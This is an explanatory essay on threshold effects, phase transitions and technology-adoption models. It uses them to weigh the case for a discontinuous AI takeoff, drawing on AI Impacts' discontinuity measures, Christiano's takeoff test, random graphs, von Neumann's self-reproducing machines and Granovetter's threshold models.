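# Threshold-driven sudden change in technology and the case for a discontinuous AI takeoff

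## What counts as sudden change, and what takeoff means

A threshold is a value of some gradually changing quantity at which a system's behaviour changes in kind. Water on a stove warms steadily and then boils. A growing lump of uranium does little until it reaches critical mass, when a chain reaction can sustain itself. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale state as some control quantity passes a critical value. *Intelligence is not Artificial* reports that in 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of the Xerox PARC research laboratory, studied the phase transitions that computational systems might undergo as they become bigger and more complex.

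The strong form of the idea is that a complex system with many layers can reorganise abruptly once its complexity passes a threshold. On this view, human decisions, such as funding a technology heavily or adopting it everywhere, can make the change almost instantaneous. AI may be such a system, and if so, it could go from useful to overwhelming with little warning, even after years that looked calm.

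Complexity alone does not guarantee an abrupt change. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology as a set of components whose designs depend on one another. In its simulations, costs fell steadily with small fluctuations under some patterns of dependence, and in random steps with flat stretches between them under others. Qualitative change can also be gradual. *future ml systems will be qualitatively different* uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from greater scale and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. Uranium is a sharp case, while specialisation is more gradual. People can therefore have years of warning before a growing system becomes qualitatively different.

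### Three kinds of sudden change

People use the word "sudden" for at least three patterns, which these invented series show year by year.

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 144 | 146 | 148 |
| Rate change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 | 124 | 134 |
| Smooth but fast growth | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |

In a level jump, the capability rises abruptly, here by 40 units in year 3, and then goes back to growing by 2 units a year. In a rate change, the yearly gain increases from 2 units to 10 and stays there, without a one-time jump. By year 7, this series (154) has overtaken the one that jumped (152). The bottom row triples every year, so anyone who knew that rule could have predicted every figure, even though two thirds of the growth comes in the final year.

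Real records mix these patterns. When jet-propelled vehicles began setting the world land speed record in the 1960s, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. The first jet-propelled record-holder was not much faster than its predecessors, so the change was mainly in the rate of improvement.

Someone living through such an episode may be unable to tell which kind it is. If the yearly gain in the table had risen from 2 to 40 and stayed there, the value in year 3 would be 144, the same as in the level jump, and the two cases would not differ until year 4.

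### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A leap of 40 units means little until one knows how fast the metric was moving before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, therefore converts jumps into time. A discontinuity, in this usage, is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, and its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. It is not a break in the mathematical sense. A metric that has been gaining 2 units a year and gains 40 at once has jumped 20 years. If the 40 units arrive over the course of a year, as in the table, one subtracts the year that passed anyway:

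jump in years = (gain ÷ past gain per year) − years elapsed = 40 ÷ 2 − 1 = 19

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years it puts a metric ahead of its past trend. In its worked example, a metric that had been growing by 2 units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That is a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios. If a metric that has doubled every two years suddenly rises eightfold, it has made three doublings, or six years of progress. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Because sparse or noisy data make almost any new point look surprising, a researcher also judges whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend, and only those that do count as robust.

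By this measure, AI Impacts records no discontinuity if a metric stands still for a century and then makes all the progress that the earlier trend predicted for that century. A technology could therefore advance in regular steps forever without producing a discontinuity. Studies of punctuated equilibrium (long periods of little change interrupted by short periods of concentrated change) look for exactly this pattern. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, point out that the long-run growth rate is the same whether a given total gain comes in many small increments or within a short interval. Evidence that a technology advances in steps therefore does not by itself show that the steps exceed the trend.

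First appearances also need separate treatment. When a factory builds the first scooter of some brand, the number of those scooters in the world goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on the previous flat trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside because every metric that starts at zero has such a jump. If the new thing matters, some broader metric with a longer history should usually jump too.

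### The choice of curve and the choice of metric

The measured size of any jump depends on a judgment about the past trend. Suppose a quantity triples every year for ten years, from 1 to 59,049. A straight line between those two points rises by about 5,905 a year, so the next tripling, a gain of 118,098, counts as a discontinuity of 19 years, the same size as the level jump in the table. The discontinuity is zero if one fits an exponential curve instead.

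Historical data are rarely as clean as that series, so the size of a jump can depend on which trend is fitted. The steamship Great Eastern, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compared it with the largest British warships and found a jump equal to around 400 years of progress on a linear or exponential trend. But warship size had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards the vertical at a finite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the jump is only 11 or 13 years. In the land speed data, moving away from a single straight line made the jumps larger instead. AI Impacts found no jump above ten years with one line through all the records, but found four, of 12 to 25 years, after dividing the records into several linear trends.

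Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the metric as much as the curve. When the first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858, ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London, and the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. This was an enormous jump for short messages, but Grace calculates that ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The number of people using a technology can also change abruptly while its performance improves in small steps, as in a 1999 model by Loch and Huberman, cited by M'Hamdi and Jeong, in which users resist switching.

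This difficulty is greater for AI because nobody agrees on the natural unit of intelligence. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. On the right metric, progress is equally fast in both years, but people at the time do not have that metric, and the change is sudden by the measures they care about. The years-of-progress measure can still be useful, but "AI progress is continuous" is an incomplete statement until someone names the metric, and a smooth curve found only afterwards would have given nobody any warning.

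### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more definite test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. World output now doubles in about 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, so a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense means growth more than six times as fast as today's, followed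 by even faster growth.

A reply beneath the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works out where the boundary falls in a simple case. Suppose that AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output set at 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The rise from 1.01 to 2 is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

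If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, on an equally smooth curve, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output rises that year from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. In the four years before, AI added only about 12% to world output, far short of a doubling. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, although AI output never departed from its trend. A takeoff can be both continuous and very fast, because continuity depends on the size of each step relative to the trend, not on how long the takeoff lasts.

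*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, also distinguishes a discontinuity around the human level from an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Either can happen without the other, and the post places Christiano among those who expect an explosion with no discontinuity beforehand. The distinction matters because if each system is only slightly better than the last, people can study weaker versions before they face the dangerous ones, even if they have only months to do so.

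Christiano's test measures capability imperfectly because output also depends on other factors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy. Regulation or slow adoption could hold output down while capabilities improve. AI might also remain too small a share of the economy to noticeably affect output until shortly before it dominates, as in the tenfold example. Growth in world output could then look abrupt even if the technology had improved gradually.

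### Continuity in inputs and continuity in time

Progress in AI can also be smooth when plotted against inputs (computation, data and research effort) but jagged when plotted against time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", defined as no large jumps in capability given continuous inputs of computation and research effort. This assumption does not specify how quickly capability will grow over calendar time. The paper also assumes that automated research could set off accelerating growth through a feedback loop. The two assumptions are compatible because more research per month produces more progress per month, even if each unit of research yields the same progress as before.

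Suppose a model's score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in training computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which would raise the score by about 6 points a year. If a developer then trains a model with a thousand times the previous maximum, the score rises 30 points at once. This is a level jump of about five years' progress when scores are plotted against time, but the new model is exactly on the existing trend line when they are plotted against computation.

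This distinction separates two mechanisms that the opening claim combines. With a true threshold in the system, a small increase in inputs, such as computation, would produce a large change in ability. Human decisions change the inputs themselves, so they can produce a sudden change over time even without a threshold. The Great Eastern looks like an example of the second mechanism, because Grace could find no better explanation for its size than that Brunel thought such a ship was a good idea.

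### Yardsticks and kinds of evidence

To look for either sort of jump in AI, researchers need a numerical measure of capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, so steady improvement can look like a leap in the middle of the scale. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so the result depends less on the quirks of any single test.

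Such measurements can reveal a level jump or a rate change that has already happened, but a smooth record up to human ability does not establish what happens above it, so other evidence is needed. Mathematical models of networks, adoption and self-improving research can show which assumptions produce a threshold, but not whether AI satisfies them. The history of industries and inventions provides a base rate for jumps and some idea of the circumstances in which they occur. Experiments on neural networks come closest to a controlled test, because researchers can vary a network's size or training and see whether an ability appears abruptly, and whether it still does under a different metric. Analogies with human evolution or the atomic bomb can suggest a mechanism for a sudden leap, but finding out whether that mechanism operates in AI requires studying AI itself.

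## Mathematical models of thresholds in networks and hierarchies

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early and influential claim that machines change in kind once they are complex enough, in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks later edited the lectures for the posthumous book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it must contain a full description of them and rules for assembling them, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But living organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, far more complicated descendants.

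He answered that there is a critical size below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, a machine can build others of equal or greater complexity, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". By complexity he meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations are, though he thought even a crude count of parts would show the same threshold.

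### What von Neumann proved

Von Neumann supported half of this claim with a construction in which elementary parts float in a container. Machine A reads a tape that describes some machine X and builds X from the parts. Machine B copies tapes. A control unit, C, first has B make two copies of the tape, then has A build X while using up one of them, and then attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. If the tape describes A, B and C together, they build a second A, B and C with its own tape, so the machine has reproduced itself. The tape needs no description of itself, because B copies it.

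If the tape also describes another device D, the offspring include D. A random change in the description of D passes to later generations, but a change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann considered this heritable mutation essential because even growing crystals reproduce themselves in a naive sense. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe his goal as a minimum complexity for evolution rather than for copying.

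The construction refutes the argument from machine tools, since it is a machine that builds its equal, but it does not show what the critical size is. Von Neumann guessed that the number of parts was "in the millions", given one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate and that nobody yet knew how to measure complexity. In 1952 he started a detailed version on a grid of identical cells. He left it unfinished, and Burks worked out how to complete the design. In that manuscript von Neumann promised a proof of self-reproduction, but he thought the question of whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency still needed to be formulated more clearly.

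Later work defined the threshold more precisely, using a different quantity. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* assigns each entity a "generation rank" and proves that rank usually falls from parent to offspring and that a threshold of rank exists. In an application of this theory to a simple robot arm that assembles copies of itself, small placement errors grow from one generation to the next until reproduction fails, unless feedback corrects them. The arm therefore crosses the threshold by becoming more accurate, which a designer can achieve without making it much bigger.

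None of these mathematical models specifies how fast change happens. A machine just above von Neumann's threshold might need a century to build a slightly better successor, so the threshold alone implies neither a jump in the level of capability nor a fast takeoff.

### The random graph

A random graph is a simpler system with an exact threshold. It consists of a very large number of nodes, with links placed at random between pairs of them. Let c be the average number of links per node, and let a cluster be a set of nodes connected by paths of links. When c is below 1, every cluster is tiny compared with the network, but when c is above 1, one giant cluster contains a share of the nodes that does not shrink toward zero as the network grows. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* credits the discovery to Ray Solomonoff and Anatol Rapoport and, independently, to Paul Erdős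 and Alfréd Rényi. *Introduction to graphs* dates Erdős and Rényi's theorem to 1960 and points out that the quantity controlling the transition is part of the network's structure, unlike the temperature or pressure that controls a physical phase transition.

The size of the giant cluster follows from a short argument. Let S be the share of nodes inside it. A node lies outside only if none of its links leads in. On average cS of its links do lead in, and because the links fall at random, the chance that none does is e^(−cS). This chance must equal the share of nodes outside, 1 − S, so

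S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) explains graphically why a second solution appears once c exceeds 1. The right-hand side, plotted against S, starts at zero with slope c and then bends downwards. It can meet the line y = S a second time only if it starts out steeper than that line, which has slope 1.

| Average links per node (c) | Share of nodes in the giant cluster (S) | Average cluster size for a node outside it |
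|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

As the average number of links per node, c, rises from 1 to 1.5, the giant cluster's share of the network, S, grows continuously from zero to more than half. Just above the threshold at c = 1, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so at c = 1.01 the giant cluster holds only about 2% of the nodes. At the threshold, the slope of S against c jumps from 0 to 2. If c rose steadily over the years, an observer tracking S would see a sudden change in its growth rate but no jump in S itself.

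In a fold, by contrast, the state that the system occupies ceases to exist. Suppose that a quantity x changes at the rate h + x − x³, where h is an outside pressure that rises slowly. When h is 0, x can rest at −1 or at 1. The system is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions and stays in one until something pushes it into the other. If x starts at −1, its resting point rises with h and reaches −0.58 when h is 0.385. That resting point then disappears, and x moves to the upper one, which is now at 1.15. A small reduction in h will not bring x back, because the upper resting point exists until h falls to −0.385.

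One can study a random graph when its giant cluster contains 2% of the nodes, before the cluster reaches 50%. The system at the fold has no resting point between −0.58 and 1.15 where one could study it. The case for a discontinuous takeoff therefore requires something like a fold, or a continuous transition so steep that people cross it in one step. Some models of technology adoption do contain folds, but the jump is in the number of users.

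### Huberman and Hogg's prediction for AI

Huberman and Hogg's 1987 study, *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, predicted that large AI systems would change their behaviour abruptly as their parts became more connected. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains their simplest model as a tree of processes in which each process sets off z others on average. The expected total number of processes is 1 + z + z² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The same sum describes a nuclear chain reaction, which is a common model for self-improving AI.

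Real systems are finite, which makes the transition less sharp. In a tree with ten levels, raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the expected total from 6.5 processes to 16. In a tree with a hundred levels, the same change increases it from 10 to about 138,000. A researcher who experimented only on the small tree would have little reason to expect such a large jump in the bigger one.

Search is the application most closely related to ability. Suppose a program has to find one goal at the bottom of a tree that is a hundred levels deep and has ten branches at every point. A rule of thumb lets it discard most of the wrong branches without exploring them. If the rule discards 89% of them, an effective 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 branches remain to explore at each point, and Luu's formula implies a search of roughly 700,000 points. If the rule discards 91%, the effective number is 0.9 and the search covers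 fewer than 500 points. An improvement of two percentage points has made the search over a thousand times smaller. With only ten levels, the same improvement shrinks the search by less than half. This is a plausible way for a small gain in inputs to produce a large gain in performance, provided that the task is a deep search and the rule's accuracy happens to be near the critical value, which is 90% in this example.

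In *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (1987), Shrager, Hogg and Huberman tested the prediction on a computer. In a spreading activation network, each node stands for an item such as a memory. An active node passes activity to its neighbours while its own activity decays, and the nodes most closely related to the starting point are the most active. The network's behaviour depends on the average number of links per node, the rate α at which activity flows to neighbours, and the rate γ at which it decays.

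The team generated random networks of 100 nodes, kept one node permanently switched on, and ran 25 trials per experiment. In two experiments, they raised the number of links from 20 to 100, with α at 1.5 times γ. Since every link has two ends, the theoretical threshold of one link per node falls at 50 links. The share of active nodes rose smoothly with the number of links, as they expected in such a small network. The threshold was easier to see in the variation between trials, where the spread of results divided by their average peaked at about 50 links.

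In the other two experiments they fixed the number of links at 20 or 70 and raised the ratio of α to γ from two thirds to one and a half. The network always settled when the ratio was below 1, but above 1 activity grew until it hit a limit at which the program stopped. If every active node has a neighbour, total activity gains a share α and loses a share γ at each step, so with a constant input of one unit per step it settles at 1/(γ − α). This total is 5 units when α is 0.4 and γ is 0.6, and 25 units when they are 0.48 and 0.52, but there is no resting level when α and γ are equal.

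Shrager and colleagues concluded that designers should expect abrupt transitions where they had generally assumed smooth changes in performance. Their experiments are better evidence for where the thresholds lie than for how abrupt they are. Activity exploded above a ratio of 1 partly because the update rule sets no upper limit on it. More activity also does not mean more ability, since a memory in which everything activates everything else is useless for picking out related items. The networks did not learn. The connectivity threshold is at one link per node, whereas a unit in a modern neural network commonly takes input from hundreds or thousands of others. Such a network is far past this threshold before training begins, and making it larger does not cross the threshold again.

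### Hierarchy and intermediate steps

Random links are a poor description of most things people design. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) that complex systems usually consist of nested subsystems, and he explained why with a parable about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and have to stop work to answer the telephone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the unit in his hands.

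Suppose there is a 1% chance that the telephone rings each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of about 0.00004 (0.99^1000). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but each attempt succeeds about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. The expected number of additions per watch is about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, so the ratio is closer to 2,000, but this still supports the point that complex things evolve much faster if stable intermediate forms exist.

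Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Over short periods each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it responds only to their overall effect. An engineer can, for example, replace a car's battery without redesigning its brakes. The structure that speeds up evolution therefore also keeps most changes local, which counts against the idea that greater complexity alone makes a system ready to reorganise all at once. This fits the simulations in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, where the pattern of dependence between components determined whether costs fell smoothly or in steps.

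However, modules offer only limited protection against spreading changes. If the parts within each module are all connected, we can treat whole modules as the nodes of a random graph, and a giant cluster forms once the average module has more than one link to other modules. A module of a hundred parts can easily have that many. A change stays local when the links do not transmit it. For example, a new battery with the same voltage and terminals forces nothing else to change, but one with a different voltage may force many changes.

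W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated both sides of this in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006). Their program began with an elementary logic gate and a list of needs, which were logical functions such as AND, comparison or the addition of binary numbers. It repeatedly wired existing circuits together at random. If a new combination met an unmet need, or met a need better or more efficiently than the existing circuit did, the program kept it as a component for later combinations.

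The program produced complicated circuits, including one that adds two eight-bit numbers. About 10^177,554 different functions have the 16 inputs and 9 outputs of such a circuit, so blind search would never have found it. The program found it by first producing simpler circuits that each met an intermediate need. When Arthur and Polak removed those needs, the complicated circuits did not appear.

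When a better circuit replaced an old one, components used only in the old one could fall out of use, followed by their own components. Most of these waves of replacement were small, but a few were large. Arthur and Polak took the distribution of sizes as evidence of self-organised criticality, in which a system moves on its own to a state where a small disturbance can set off a cascade of almost any size. If so, nobody could predict which improvement would cause a large wave.

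These waves are changes in which circuits remain in use, and a large wave can follow a modest improvement in performance. Useful intermediate circuits come first, which is evidence against a sudden leap from nothing to great ability. Progress can still be uneven, because once a missing building block exists, several circuits that need it come within reach together. The experimenters also chose the list of needs, which affected how closely the intermediate steps were spaced.

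### A simulated ceiling on AI

Crossing a threshold can also make a system worse. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI systems may plateau or become unstable once their complexity passes a critical point. Their simulation represents an AI system as 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmark scores between 0 and 1, and uses the average score as the measure of complexity. Each score starts between 0 and 0.7 and receives a random gain, usually positive, at every step. Once the average reaches 0.8, the program replaces these gains with random noise that averages zero and is scaled by a volatility factor.

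The simulated scores rose in an orderly way up to 0.8 and became erratic afterwards, almost entirely because of the model's assumptions. Susnjak and colleagues call 0.8 "an arbitrary marker", and the erratic behavior would have started at 0.6 if they had chosen that value instead. Progress stalls because the noise averages zero. The noise also tends to lower the average score, because no score can exceed 1 and 0.8 is closer to that ceiling than to the floor. The same framework would have produced a takeoff if the programmers had specified larger gains above 0.8. The instability does not come from interactions between capabilities, because the equations that update the scores link them only through their average. The paper acknowledges that treating capabilities as independent is an oversimplification.

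The simulation does test whether an observer could detect such a change from benchmark scores. The detector tracks how quickly the spread of scores is growing. A detection counts as correct if it comes within ten steps after the threshold, so the test does not measure advance warning. On new simulations the detector succeeded 63% of the time with 2 benchmarks and 96% with 20. In the journal version, Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026) compare it with two established techniques and find that different methods pick up different kinds of instability. They also connect their hypothesis with the uneven abilities of large language models, although a model can be good at one task and bad at another without being unstable over time. According to the 2024 paper, the language models of the day were more likely to level off than to cross the threshold, for reasons such as a shortage of training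 text. Those reasons do not come from the simulation.

### What a forecast would need

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), studied a threshold whose location can be predicted. One problem they examined was finding a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. In theory, the critical average number of links per node in a random network of N nodes is ln N + ln ln N, which is about 6.1 for 100 nodes and 8.8 for 1,000. They generated 20 random networks at each setting and found that the proportion with such a route rose steeply from almost 0 to almost 1 around the predicted value, and more steeply in larger networks. The time a search program needed peaked at the same place. The search is quick well below the threshold because the program soon runs out of possibilities, and quick well above it because routes are plentiful.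 Near the threshold, it takes longer because the program keeps pursuing routes that fail only at the end.

Cheeseman and colleagues could therefore say whether a new problem was likely to be hard before anyone tried to solve it. They had a control quantity they could count, a formula for its critical value, and networks large enough for a sharp transition. For AI as a whole, researchers have a partial control quantity, since they can estimate the computation used to train a model. Experiments on trained networks have located thresholds for particular tasks, but no theory gives an amount of computation at which general ability changes in kind.

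Strictly speaking, only infinite systems have sharp thresholds, so size matters. Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, proved that transitions must occur in certain infinite models of brain tissue, while their finite counterparts may have no phase transition in the classical sense. The finite models can still show distinct changes in temporary behaviour as a quantity passes a critical value. In a random graph of n nodes, the transition is spread over a range of c about n^(−1/3) wide, which is roughly 0.2 for the 100 nodes that Shrager and colleagues used and 0.01 for a million. A large neural network easily has enough parts for a sharp transition. The AI industry has too few leading developers for one, so any abrupt change at that level would have to come from another mechanism, such as a fold or a single large decision.

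If the critical value is unknown, the system's behaviour may still give some warning. In the fold described above, x returns to its resting point after a small disturbance, but it does so more slowly the closer the system is to the fold. Its characteristic recovery time is 0.5 units when h is 0, about 1.2 when h is 0.3 and about 5 when h is 0.38. Shrager and colleagues' experiments showed the same slowing near a ratio of 1, as well as the peak in fluctuations near 50 links.

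Such signals are hard to use for AI progress. Shrager and colleagues could rebuild their network and run it again at every setting, but AI has only one history, in which the methods, hardware and tests all change together. The signals also don't show whether a jump or a gentler transition is coming. In the random graph, the average cluster size rises without limit as c approaches 1, yet the giant cluster that forms past that point grows continuously from zero.

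The warnings also come late. Halfway to the threshold, the average cluster has 2 nodes, and 90% of the way there it has 10. If c doubled every year, an observer who became alarmed when the average cluster reached 10 nodes would have less than eight weeks before the threshold. A developer who trained a model with a thousand times as much computation as the previous one could skip the range in which the warning would have appeared.

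## Models of adoption, and how human decisions speed up a switch

A technology can quickly go from rare to universal even though its performance improves no faster than before. This can happen when people benefit from using what others use, such as a telephone standard, a file format or a payment app. Loch and Huberman (1999) modelled this effect in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, twelve years after Huberman and Hogg's work on phase transitions in AI.

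In one model of adoption, an old and a new technology both improve in small steps, and people repeatedly choose between them based on uncertain perceptions of their performance. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people use it. The population then has two stable states, one with the old technology as the standard and one with the new. It can stay in one state for a long time and then move suddenly to the other. The timing depends on how fast each technology improves and how strongly the population resists switching. People may keep the old technology after the new one has overtaken it if resistance is strong, or adopt the new one before it is as good if resistance is weak.

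### A worked example

A simplified version shows where the barrier comes from. Let g be the new technology's lead in quality, leaving aside how many people use it. Let a be the benefit of sharing a technology with the whole population, so that sharing it with half the population is worth a/2. If a share s of people use the new technology, choosing it is worth g + a × s more than having nothing in common with anyone on the old one, and choosing the old one is worth a × (1 − s). The new technology is therefore the better choice when

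s > 1/2 − g/(2a)

Suppose that g is zero in year 0 and grows by 0.05 a year.

| Year | Quality lead (g) | Share needed to tip everyone, a = 1 | Share needed to tip everyone, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 40% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 30% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.6 | 20% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When a is 1, nobody has a reason to move first until year 20, when the new technology's lead equals the whole benefit of common use. The old state then ceases to exist, much as at a fold, and use of the new technology goes from 0 to 100%, although its lead grew by 0.05 that year, the same amount as in every other year. If just over 40% of users had coordinated to switch in year 4, everyone else would have been better off following them, and the switch would have come 16 years earlier.

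The switch in year 20 also gives each user a real benefit of one full unit of quality at once, equal to 20 years' growth in the lead. But the new technology was almost that good the year before, and the jump consists of improvements that had accumulated unused. If users had switched in year 4, they would have gained only 0.2 units at once, followed by gradual gains.

Nobody in this version tries the new technology by mistake, whereas Loch and Huberman's users are unsure which technology performs better. Suppose each person makes the wrong choice one time in ten. In year 12, with a at 1, a group of ten tips as soon as three of them choose the new technology in the same round, which happens about 7% of the time. In a population of a thousand, more than 200 people would have to make that mistake in the same round, which practically never happens. Just before year 0, when the new technology is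 still slightly worse, six of the ten would have to choose it in the same round, which happens about once in 7,000 rounds. A small group can therefore switch to a worse technology by luck, while a large population may need a deliberate push even to adopt a better one.

*Thresholds Models of Technological Transitions* (Zeppini, Frenken and Kupers, 2014) reviews seven models of such switches and derives the same tipping rule, expressed in numbers of users. In another of its examples, people meet in pairs and benefit only if both use the same technology. The old technology is worth 1 to each of them and the new one is worth 4, but switching costs 2. Everyone would gain by moving together, but because of the switching cost, 60% of the population has to adopt the new technology before the rest have a reason to follow.

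The barrier depends on people benefiting from using the same technology as others. Zeppini and colleagues also describe the classic substitution model, which leaves out this benefit. In that model, a better technology always replaces a worse one and doesn't need to reach a critical mass first.

### When people differ

Users in the worked example all switch at the same moment because they are identical, but real people differ in how many others must switch before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot unprompted, one will join if there is already one rioter, one if there are two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts rioting, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who would join one rioter is replaced by someone who would join only after seeing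 two, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, and no one could distinguish them by surveying average attitudes.

Granovetter found a similar jump with a more natural spread of thresholds. He kept the average threshold at 25 people and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual thresholds spread around that average. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold had not changed, but enough people now had low thresholds to set off those with higher ones.

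Even a forecaster who knew a population's attitudes exactly could give only the odds of a particular switch, not the outcome. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large city in which thresholds from 0% to 99% are equally common. In 37% of the crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14% one person starts and nobody follows. So little or nothing happens in about half the crowds, purely because of who was drawn.

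Differences between people can also make adoption gradual. The Central Bank of Costa Rica launched a payment app called SINPE in May 2015. It is a good test because an app for sending money to other people is useless if nobody else has it. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, analysed records of every transaction. By 2021 more than 60% of adults had adopted the app, and adoption had grown at a constant rate since the launch.

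To test whether people respond to others' adoption, Alvarez and colleagues studied workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and moved to firms where a different share of colleagues used SINPE. They found a sizable effect. Because a layoff is largely outside the worker's control, a change in app use afterwards is better evidence of colleagues' influence than a simple comparison of workplaces, where people who are keen on such apps may have ended up working together.

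The theoretical model of Alvarez and colleagues has two stable outcomes, no adoption and high adoption, and a critical mass below which adoption may never take off. Adoption jumps in the model if each person's potential benefit from the app is fixed, but spreads gradually if that benefit varies randomly over time, because people then have a reason to wait for others to join and for their own circumstances to change. Costa Rica is a clear case in which use of the app depended on others' use but grew steadily, without a sudden switch. This does not prove that waiting made the growth gradual, because Alvarez and colleagues also had to include the spread of information about the app when they fitted the model to the data.

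Three quarters of the app's transactions were between co-workers, neighbours or relatives, which suggests another explanation. If each family or workplace switches abruptly but on a different date, the national total can still rise smoothly.

### Pushes, orders and money

The claim that human decisions can make a technological change almost instantaneous covers three kinds of action. People can push a bistable system over its barrier, order every part of a hierarchy to change at once, or concentrate money on a single goal.

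A push works only if the system has a second stable state to move to, and its effect depends on timing. In the worked example, a campaign that persuades 35% of users to switch in year 4 has no lasting effect, because they are better off going back. The same campaign in year 8 leads everyone to switch. Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition*, call such a push a "kick", meaning a change in the system's current state. They contrast it with a "shift", which changes the rules under which the system moves. The last column of the table illustrates a shift, in which a new converter lets users of the two technologies work together and so halves the benefit of using the same one. The old standard then collapses in year 10 instead of year 20, without any campaign.

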